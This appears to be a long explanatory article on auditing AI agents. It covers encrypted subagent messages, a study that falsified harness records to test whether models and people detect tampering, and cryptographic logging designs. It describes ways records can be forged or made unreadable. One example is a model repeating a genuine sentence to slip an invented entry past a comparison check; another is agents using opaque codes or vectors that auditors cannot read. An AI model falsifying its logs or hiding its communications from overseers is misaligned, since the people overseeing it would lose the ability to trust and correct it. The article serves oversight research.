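Many developers suspect that OpenAI encrypts the messages to stop rivals from copying its models. A rival can train a weaker model on a stronger one's output, which is called distillation, and well-written instructions to subagents would be useful training material. The Decoder considers this plausible and mentions recent suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI distilled its GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Some Hacker News commenters had a related theory about resellers, who pass customers' requests to OpenAI and could collect the traffic.

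OpenAI encrypted the messages of its larger models but left those of Luna, the smallest, readable. This seems to support the copying theory, but the difference may only reflect timing, since Vaughan reports that Luna was still running on the first version of the multi-agent system, which never had encryption. OpenAI can't be protecting its standing instructions on how agents should cooperate, because the guide includes them in full. If it is protecting a secret, it is how a trained model words a particular task.

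The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI encrypts the messages for data privacy. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate results and has customers send them back later, so OpenAI doesn't have to store readable copies on its servers. This explains why the developer's machine stores the message, but not why the developer can't read it, since OpenAI would store just as little if the developer's copy were readable. If OpenAI is worried that someone might alter the message before returning it, a digital signature would reveal the change and keep the text readable.

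Vaughan suggests that a third motive is to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. Encrypting the message in transit can't achieve this, because the subagent's model receives the decrypted text and an attacker who can manipulate the model can still get it to repeat that text.

Of these motives, only preventing copying gives OpenAI a reason to keep the messages from the developer in particular. It is a real commercial interest, but it concerns the few customers who might train a rival model, and the encryption keeps all customers from reading the messages.

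### A readable copy for the operator

Under the proposal in the GitHub complaint, OpenAI would keep delivering the encrypted message but also store a readable copy on the developer's machine. As Vaughan describes it, developers could choose encrypted messages alone, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plain text throughout. The copy would appear in the local history and on the developer's screen. It could hold up to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English, enough for most tasks but not for one with a long document pasted in.

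Vaughan argues that this satisfies both sides, because the message to the subagent stays encrypted while the operator can read the copy. Whether it would satisfy OpenAI depends on why OpenAI encrypts the messages. If the aim is privacy, the copy does no harm, because it would be stored on a machine that already holds the developer's code and the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI would not have to keep it on its servers.

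If the aim is to prevent copying, the proposal defeats it. A rival could get the task texts by opening an account and choosing to receive readable copies alongside the encrypted version. OpenAI could limit the damage by offering the copies only to vetted business customers, under a contract that forbids training on them. It could also encrypt each copy with the customer's own key, which would keep resellers from reading it. Neither measure would stop a customer willing to break the contract.

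The proposal also has a weakness as an auditing method. In Vaughan's diagram, the main agent's model supplies both the encrypted message and the readable copy. If the model writes them separately, they may differ, and the developer has no way to compare them. The copy might give the limit as $20,000 when the message the subagent read gave it as $22,000. A sounder design would give the operator a key to the encrypted message itself, so that the operator and the subagent read the same text. However, a rival with an account would then be able to read it too.

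It is unclear whether OpenAI has formally answered the request. In one post, Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined it because the system was still under development. In another post two days later, he writes that OpenAI had not officially responded.

Meanwhile, developers can instruct the main agent to write each task to a file before delegating it. Vaughan recommends this but warns that the model may not always comply. The file may also differ from the message, as the proposed copy might. A rival could collect task descriptions in the same way, and approximate wording would probably be enough for training, but an auditor trying to establish who got the price limit wrong needs the exact words.

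A commenter on Hacker News suggested a more reliable method: having the model start subagents through a tool the developer has built. When a model calls such a tool, OpenAI's API sends the contents of the call in plain text, because the developer's software has to carry it out. The manufacturer's harness would receive the task, record it and pass exactly that text to a new agent. The manufacturer would have to build and maintain this system itself, and OpenAI's models might delegate less skilfully through it than through the tool they were trained to use.

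## What a record must guarantee before it counts as evidence

A record counts as evidence only if someone who was absent from the run, and has no reason to trust whoever wrote the record, can verify that it is accurate, unaltered and complete. Even if OpenAI gave the manufacturer a readable record of the messages between its agents, the record might not match what the subagent received, someone might have edited it since, or a later message that raised the $20,000 limit might be missing.

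A record must be attributable, unaltered, complete, true and intelligible to count as evidence. It can have any four of these properties and lack the fifth.

### Five properties

A record is attributable if an auditor can trace each entry to the agent, program or person that produced it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent and a human buyer share one purchasing account. The record may contain every message word for word, including an acceptance at $20,500, without showing whether the agent or the human sent that acceptance.

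A record is unaltered if its entries are the same now as when the harness wrote them. If the harness mistakenly logs the $20,500 price as $25,000 and an employee later overwrites it with the right figure, the record becomes true and stays complete and readable. But an auditor who discovers the edit can't tell whether it was honest. Accountants avoid this problem by leaving the wrong entry in place and adding a correcting one.

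A record is complete if nothing that bears on the auditor's question is missing. The two negotiating agents might exchange nine messages, but the record might hold only eight, all genuine and unaltered. If the buyer's agent revealed its budget in the missing message, the auditor will not find the leak.

A record is true if its entries match what happened. A faulty harness might log "limit check passed" before each acceptance without ever running the check. Those entries would be false even if nobody had changed or removed anything in the record and everyone knew which program wrote them. A true record can still contain false statements by agents. If the buyer's agent claims to have a rival quote of $16,000 when it has none, a true record reproduces the claim exactly. That proves the agent made the claim, but not that the quote exists.

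A record is intelligible if the auditor can understand it. For the developer, the record of Codex's encrypted tasks may fail only this requirement, since the ciphertext in the history can be the exact message, from a named agent, with nothing missing. In their principles for managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also distinguish being able to reconstruct an agent's actions from being able to understand them.

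An auditor also needs to know how each entry came about. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on agents' records, distinguishes what software recorded as it happened, what a person or model inferred afterwards, and what the agent reported about itself. In the sale, the acceptance at $20,500 is a recorded event. The agent's explanation that the supplier was about to withdraw is a self-report. A finding that the agent would have refused if it had received the right limit is an inference. Testing it would mean rerunning the negotiation with that limit, because a log can show that one agent sent another a message but not that the message changed the outcome.

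### What a hash chain proves

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the records that harnesses write can meet such a standard. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what it did.

They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen lacked even that. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no such record. No human rechecked this finding, and the audit left out products with unpublished source code, such as Claude Code.

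A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the links after it. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written, and these entries were false when aider wrote them. A digital signature from the same harness would also have verified, and would have shown only which harness was responsible.

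Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a popular harness, can handle only one tool call at a time. If the model's reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it with a message to send just one, but the saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. SWE-agent dropped replies for this reason, or for one other, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. If the manufacturer's agent ran on such a harness and tried to accept $20,500 while also making another call, the auditor would never learn of the attempt.

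Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 records would mislead a reader, even though nobody had tampered with them. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### What readers notice

To test whether a careful reader could catch what a hash chain misses, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, which gave 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

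Three models then read the records of the first 140 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When given only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%.

The models did much worse when they had to say whether anyone had altered a record. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding an invented one. Three human volunteers read each copy. The last row of the table gives the result for a second writer, on the runs with GPT-5.5.

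| Who checked | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human readers, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Second writer | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Gemini caught more alterations than the others largely because it flagged more records of every kind, including two in five unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, but it still flagged 5% of unaltered records. If one record in a hundred had been altered, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

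These figures apply to careful forgeries, and clumsier ones would be easier to catch. The researchers repaired their alteration script five times, until a strong model shown the original and the altered copy side by side could no longer identify the altered one.

The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 18 percentage points more of its quotations as supported than a mechanical check did. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 55 for Gemini. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages were not in the material. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to identify which parts of a record are trustworthy.

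The question also affected what the models detected. Claude Sonnet 5 identified all 14 invented sentences in aider's false records when the researchers asked directly whether the records were faithful, but when they asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. Missing replies were harder to detect, even with the direct question. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

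### Why a second writer succeeds where a better reader fails

A more capable reader may catch an invented entry because it contradicts the rest of the record, but a missing entry may leave no contradiction to find. If two different runs would produce the same record, no reader can tell from that record which one took place. For example, a model that sends three calls, gets a refusal and then sends one call can leave the same SWE-agent record as a model that sends only that one call. Newer models than those in the study will probably catch more invented entries, but they can't recover information that the record doesn't contain.

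A second record of the same run, kept by separate software, supplies the missing information. Dai and colleagues made such a record, which they call the ledger, by placing logging software at the two points a harness cannot avoid: its connection to the model and its connection to the computer it works on. The software stored every request and reply at the first point, and every program started and file changed at the second.

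Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a rewritten entry. The program did not have to judge whether an entry sounded plausible. It needed a short set of rules for each record format, to split the file into entries and ignore text that a harness legitimately adds.

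Those rules made the first results hard to interpret. On the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. With a longer list of harmless differences to ignore, it flagged only one clean record, but the researchers had written part of that list after reading the records. For the runs with GPT-5.5, they fixed every rule before the first run. The comparison then caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. Its search for omissions flagged 15 of those 84, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. Every clean record failed when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too loose to flag anything.

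The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it try 100 times to get an invented entry through the comparison undetected. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. In a negotiation, a second copy of "we accept your offer" might turn one order into two. A one-line fix, which lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

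Both halves of the ledger are necessary because one can contain a false result that the other exposes. In one experiment, altered software changed a failed test into a passed one before the model saw the result, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false result. The other half of the ledger held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

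Giving the ledger to the models that read the records did not help them name the fault. The researchers did not test whether those models could find alterations when given the ledger. They might do well, but their success would then depend on having a second account.

### What a second writer cannot see

*Hearsay* covers single runs by coding agents, with one operator, not exchanges between agents. In the pump sale, a ledger on the manufacturer's side would show the limit the harness gave the model and every reply the model produced. It would not show whether a manager had authorised that limit. It also would not show what reached the supplier, although the supplier could act as a second writer for the messages it received.

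The ledger also holds only an exit code for the last tool result of a run, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. One of the two alterations missed with GPT-5.5 was to such a result. In a negotiation, the last result might well be the supplier's order confirmation, and an exit code would show that the call went through but not the final price. Such a ledger would also miss a limit check that runs entirely inside the harness, because the check starts no separate program and sends no message to the model. The manufacturer could fix both problems by having a separate service check the limit and record the confirmation.

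Whoever controls the ledger could rewrite it. The study assumed an honest operator but also found a way to test that assumption. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The operator can't tamper with a provider's copies, so they can serve as a further check on the ledger if the provider keeps and will release them. This check is less suitable when the provider's own model may be at fault.

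A second party's log also can't make an encrypted message readable. If the manufacturer logged the traffic between Codex and OpenAI, its log would contain the same ciphertext as Codex's history. Comparing the two could prove that Codex had saved every encrypted task it received, but not what any task contained.

The ledger needs a modest amount of storage. It has to be about as large as the records it checks, though in the researchers' version it was 2.78 times as large because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Confidentiality may be a bigger problem, because a ledger of this kind contains everything the harness sends to the model, including the $20,000 limit. If the manufacturer has an accounting firm run the ledger, the firm can check the record independently, but it also learns the limit.

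### What the auditable-agents paper adds

In the position paper *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. A court can assign a loss without determining either. For example, it might hold the manufacturer to its agent's $20,500 purchase regardless of what went wrong inside the manufacturer's system. The manufacturer would still need a record to find the fault and to decide whether its operator should pay.

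The paper's own five requirements are that an auditor can recover the actions, see the context they happened in, check them against policy, identify who was responsible and trust the evidence. Its most useful contribution is to add a third verdict to "complied" and "violated", which is "undecidable", for cases where the record lacks a field that the policy refers to. A record of the pump sale could contain thousands of entries and still leave the spending rule undecidable if none of them gives the limit in force at the moment of acceptance. Choosing the right fields before the run therefore matters more than logging many events.

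Nian and colleagues write that each requirement can fail while the others hold, but also that nobody can check policy on actions missing from the record. The requirements are therefore less independent than the first statement suggests. A larger problem is that none of the five requires the record to be true when the harness writes it. Their scale for trustworthy evidence runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones, which they say a third party can verify without relying on the original system. This is true of changes made after signing. But if the harness holds the signing key, a third party still relies on it for the truth of every entry, and the aider experiment shows how little a harness's own seal proves. *Hearsay*, by contrast, gives a framework full marks only if an outsider can check its log against something the framework did not write.

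The paper's evidence on how much record-keeping slows agents comes from Aegis, a tool built by some of the same researchers. Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a buying agent that made 30 tool calls would take about a quarter of a second longer in total, which is small compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. In separate trials, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

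These figures show that speed is not a reason to skip recording and checking tool calls, but they don't show that the resulting record would settle a dispute. Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so its record might show that the subagent accepted $20,500 but not which instruction led to it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited any system.

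Their survey of six open-source projects is weaker evidence that trustworthy records are missing than its total of 617 security findings suggests. Of those findings, 269 counted as critical and 134 fell in the highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. The paper describes the findings as a proxy, on the grounds that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a project may keep a full record despite many such flaws, or keep none even if it is secure. The audit in *Hearsay* looked directly for checkable records in sixteen frameworks, including two of the same six projects, and is much better evidence that such records are missing.

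### Messages that people cannot read

Even without encryption, agents may write to each other in language that people can't follow. Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so operators have a reason to shorten messages. The buyer's agent might send "17.2/14/24" to offer $17,200 for delivery in 14 days with a 24-month warranty. An auditor can read this easily if the record includes the key to the abbreviations, in the version that was in use. If the agents settle on abbreviations as they go, there may be no key. The auditor then has to infer what each term means from how the agents used it, and the other side can contest that inference.

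Internal vectors are harder to deal with. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and normally converts its results back into words. In some experimental systems, one model passes its vectors straight to another. This skips writing and rereading text, and the vectors can carry detail that a written summary would lose.

A record of a message sent as vectors could have every required property except intelligibility. The harness could store the vectors exactly, sign them and chain their hashes, and a second writer could confirm that nothing was missing, but no auditor could find a price limit by reading them. The auditor could load the vectors into the receiving model and ask it to describe them, but the description would be new output, with no original wording to check it against. The auditor would also need the same version of the model, which its provider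 may have withdrawn.

Storage is another obstacle, because a message can be very large if an agent hands over all the vectors its model has stored about a text. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, these vectors take up about 320 kilobytes per token (a word or piece of a word) at the usual precision. A 500-word message would take up roughly 200 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes as text. An operator who saves space by keeping only a hash can confirm that a set of vectors is the original, but can't recover the vectors from the hash.

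Operators can avoid these problems by requiring text wherever a message might matter in a dispute. A2A messages can carry raw data as well as text, so a company would have to configure its gateway to reject raw data from negotiating agents. Requiring text doesn't guarantee that an auditor will understand it, because ordinary-looking text can carry meaning that its reader misses. A clear explanation can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging agents' reasoning, but they also cite research from Anthropic suggesting that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

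### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that buys pumps would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). These must be events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market and overseeing its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article specifies what to log only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

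Two other articles of the Act set how long the logs must be kept. activemind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The words "under their control" could matter a great deal for encrypted messages, because a company whose history holds only ciphertext could argue that it has kept every log it controls, even though it can't read them.

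Article 12 of the Act requires automatic logs and a degree of traceability, but it does not mention hashes, signatures or protection against tampering. A company could apparently satisfy it with an ordinary file that its own staff can edit. Some technical drafts go further than the text by saying that the Act demands cryptographic proof, and so do Bengio and colleagues when they describe regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct decisions. The Act's separate cybersecurity rules in Article 15 might support a demand for better protection, and technical standards may yet specify it, but neither would ensure that the entries were true when they were written.

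The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the start dates of these duties but not the wording of the three articles. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection.

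The amendment uses penalties to address false and missing information. The EU's AI Office can order a company to preserve data and explain how its system works, if the office supervises that system, and can fine the company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the office would first have to discover that the information was wrong, which is difficult if the company's harness wrote the only record.

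## Append-only logs whose contents stay sealed

An append-only log can hold every message between agents in sealed form. Someone with the right secret can later open a single message, and an auditor can check, without reading the others, that it has not changed since it was logged. The manufacturer could log its $20,000 limit before the negotiation, keep it secret, and still prove months later what the limit was.

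Suppose the pumps sold for $19,000 and the buyer's log of the sale has eight entries:

1. A manager sets the agent's limit at $20,000.
2. The agent asks the supplier for a price.
3. The supplier asks for $21,000.
4. The agent offers $17,000.
5. The supplier lowers its price to $19,000.
6. The harness checks $19,000 against the limit.
7. The agent accepts.
8. The supplier confirms the order.

The manager now regrets the purchase and insists that the limit was $18,000.

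### Hash chains

The harness links the entries in a hash chain by writing the hash of entry 1 into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including that hash, and writes the result into entry 3. By the end, the hash of entry 8 depends on every character in the log. If the manager changes the limit in entry 1 to $18,000, the hash in entry 2 no longer matches. Correcting entry 2 breaks the link to entry 3, and so on.

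But a manager with access to the log could recompute all eight hashes in a fraction of a second. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the manager's control has a copy of a later hash. For example, the buyer's agent could include the hash of entry 6 in its acceptance. The supplier would then have a 32-byte hash that depends on the first six entries. If anyone later changed the limit, the recomputed hash would not match the supplier's copy.

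Chaining log entries together reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps its log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. Ge suggests using storage that prevents existing entries from being overwritten. Cloud companies sell this kind of storage, and a company can use it together with a chained log.

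### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Long hash chains are slow to check. To verify an early entry against the final hash, an auditor needs at least one hash for every later entry. For an entry halfway through a log of a million, that means half a million hashes, or about 16 MB. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the pump sale it has four levels:

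- At the bottom are eight hashes, H1 to H8, one for each entry.
- Above them are four: H12, which is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and likewise H34, H56 and H78.
- Above those are two: H1234 and H5678.
- At the top is the root, the hash of H1234 and H5678.

The root does the same job as the last hash in a chain, because it changes if anyone alters any entry. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry belongs to the log with that root. For entry 1, the proof consists of the hashes H2, H34 and H5678. The auditor hashes the text of entry 1 to get H1, then joins it with H2 and hashes the pair to get H12. The auditor does the same with H34 to get H1234, and with H5678 to get the root. If this matches the root that the auditor or the supplier received at the time, entry 1 is genuine. An entry with a limit of $18,000 would produce a different root.

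Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs a proof of three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 entries needs one of twenty, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

### Commitments

The proof for entry 1 contains no text from the other entries, but it contains H2, the hash of the entry next to it. Likewise, a proof for entry 2, the harmless request for a price, contains H1, the hash of the entry that sets the limit. If H1 were a bare hash, a supplier that received this proof and knew the rest of entry 1 could find a whole-dollar limit of up to $20,000 in at most 20,000 guesses.

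A commitment prevents this by having the harness add a secret random value of, say, 32 bytes to the entry before hashing it. To test a guess of $20,000, the supplier would also have to guess the random value, which has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The commitment still binds the manufacturer, because claiming a limit of $18,000 would require a second random value that gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find one. Each entry needs its own random value. Otherwise, opening one entry would expose the value that protects the others, and two entries with the same text would have the same hash.

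Guidance on agent logs often overlooks that a plain hash doesn't hide data that can be guessed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard, forbids storing agents' inputs and outputs in the log and requires plain hashes of them instead. Sharif writes that one such hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". The hash function can't be reversed, but someone who can list the likely inputs can hash each one and look for a match. An earlier version of the draft shows this weakness by accident. Its sample log of a £500 payment gives the first characters of two hashes, one of the agent's reasoning and one of the payment details. Both are evidently placeholders, and they match the hashes of the characters "1" and "2", which anyone can find with a search engine.

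A plain hash is reasonably safe for a long conversation that nobody could reconstruct word for word. But agents' tool calls are often short and follow a fixed format, so the only unknown part may be a price limit, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer.

### Opening one entry

A log can hold a commitment to a message while the message itself stays in a separate store, or it can hold the message in encrypted form. With a commitment, the message can't be recovered if the separate store is lost. An encrypted log keeps everything in one place but reveals roughly how long each message is. Some widely used encryption methods also let a dishonest sender prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under different keys. Adding a commitment to the original text prevents this.

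To open entry 1, the manufacturer gives the auditor the entry's text, its random value and the three hashes of the inclusion proof. The auditor learns that the limit was $20,000, even if the manager now claims otherwise. Opening entry 7 in the same way confirms the acceptance at $19,000, and the bargaining in between stays sealed. The supplier must not see the limit, so it has to trust the auditor's finding that the price was within it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle convince the supplier directly that the price was no higher than the committed limit.

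But an auditor who opens only entries 1 and 7 can't rule out that an entry between them lowered the limit. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate type of record for every change in an agent's authority, giving the old state, the new state, the trigger and the person responsible. If the log leaves each entry's type readable, the auditor can see that no such change occurred between entries 1 and 7. Anyone else with access to the log can see the types too, so a supplier with access could notice a change in the buyer's authority during the talks and guess that the limit had changed.

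Selective opening helps less when the auditor is looking for a leak. The auditor has to read everything the agent sent the supplier, here entries 2, 4 and 7, and must know the limit to recognise it. Opening those three messages does the manufacturer little harm, because the supplier has already read them.

### Logs that survive a break-in

*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agents' runs, traces the idea of linking records by their hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's 1991 work on proving when a document existed.

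*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses a different problem, how to protect sensitive logs on a machine that an attacker may later seize. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret. The machine uses the secret to protect one entry, then replaces it with its hash and deletes the old one. An attacker who breaks in at entry 500 finds only the current secret. Because they can't reverse the hash to recover earlier secrets, they can't read the first 499 entries or change them undetected, but they can write whatever they like from then on.

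*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) dropped the assumption that the logger is honest at the start. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that specific entries are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. A tree of hashes keeps both proofs short. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies similar methods to agents, Crosby and Wallach's proofs for a log of 80 million events took 3 KB. On the computers of the time, their system could log more than 1,750 events and answer more than 8,000 challenges per second. The method works only if auditors send challenges and keep the answers, because a logger that nobody checks can rewrite its log without being caught.

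### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a logging system for agents. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a human approved, what was executed and what changed. It also records the sources, software versions and delegation behind the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

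The recorder puts each event's full content, called the payload, in a separate store, encrypted if the operator chooses. In the log, it writes a short record with the payload's hash, the previous record's hash and some readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the records and combines its root with the previous batch's result. It can then post the new result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep, so that outsiders have a copy the operator can't change.

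Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and checked how many of the changes each layer caught:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
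| Keeping a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry holds its hash. In a negotiation, the last entry may well matter most. The trees protect it only once its batch is full, and a sale with eight entries could leave a batch of 100 open for days, so the manufacturer should close the batch as soon as the deal is done. The perfect scores follow from the mathematics and mainly show that the software works as designed. They also depend on the attacker being unable to change the roots. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that an organisation runs within its own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

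The protection adds only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper's abstract gives the added overhead as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its measurements show that these are the totals. Roughly every hundredth event takes 30 milliseconds because the recorder must close the batch and sign the result. At the prices the paper assumes, posting the results for 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These measurements come mostly from simulated events, plus 38 events from real coding runs.

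The recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key, so that single events can be opened. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't compute the others. A court that orders the company to hand over a batch key can read the whole batch. If the master secret is on the machine that runs the recorder, an intruder can read every stored payload. Schneier and Kelsey's design would have prevented this. The paper doesn't describe adding a random value to a payload before hashing it, so anyone who sees the log can test guesses about short payloads without a key.

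Sealing also makes a log harder to search. In one test, a text search of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's structured fields returned only that one. But the structured search needs readable payloads, so an auditor with three keys can't run it.

### Two drafts of a standard

No standard for agents' audit logs exists yet. The drafts by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, which has adopted neither. Such drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

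Sharif specifies a log format in which every record names the agent, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and contains the previous record's hash. Signatures are optional. The August 2026 version also requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before or after the action. This helps an auditor judge a limit check, because an entry written before the acceptance is evidence that the check could have stopped the purchase, while a later entry may only describe it. The stated order could be false, though, unless an outside timestamp supports it.

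For agents with stronger proof of identity, the draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records, on the grounds that it has no incentive to omit or change anything. That depends on who runs the component, since a gateway run by the manufacturer is independent of the agent but not of the manufacturer.

When one agent delegates to another, Sharif's format stores only a hash of the task. The operator has to keep the text in a separate system. If that text is lost, the auditor cannot read the task, much like a developer looking at Codex's encrypted tasks.

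Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an architecture in which each participant would record its own actions and independent services would store and register the records. They leave the exact format for later. They also warn that registering only hashes still leaves metadata visible. An outsider who could see the manufacturer's log grow by fifty entries in an afternoon might guess that a big purchase was under way.

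### Erasing personal data

A log that nobody can change conflicts with the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. People can often require a company to delete data about them, unless, for instance, the company needs it for legal claims. A company's price limit isn't personal data, but the messages around it might mention that the supplier's sales manager is on sick leave. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend hash-chained logs but acknowledge that complete logs conflict with the duty to keep as little personal data as possible.

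A company can make the contents of a sealed log entry unrecoverable without deleting the entry. It destroys the key that decrypts the entry or, if the entry is a commitment, the stored message and the random value used to make it. The log doesn't change, so its hashes still match.

Whether this counts as erasure depends on what remains. The EU's privacy regulators act together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which published draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) apply only in part to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but they assess the same methods that agents' logs use:

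| What the log holds | What the company destroys | What remains, according to the EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted message | Key | Unintelligible data, until someone breaks the encryption or if the key had leaked |
| Hash with a secret random value | Message and random value | A hash that should no longer be linkable to the message, if the random value was long and never leaked |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Message and random value | A useless value that reveals nothing about the original |
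| Plain hash | Message | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |

"Perfectly hiding" means that even unlimited computing power could not reveal the original. The best-known commitment of this kind, the Pedersen commitment, combines a secret number m with a random number r as C = gᵐ·hʳ. Here g and h are fixed public values in a number system where finding an unknown exponent is extremely hard. For every possible price m, some r gives the same C, so once the company has destroyed r, C fits $18,000 and $20,000 equally well. But the commitment binds the company only as long as finding exponents remains hard. Someone who could do it, perhaps with a large quantum computer, could open C as any price. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so a company has to choose whether erasure or evidence gets the stronger guarantee.

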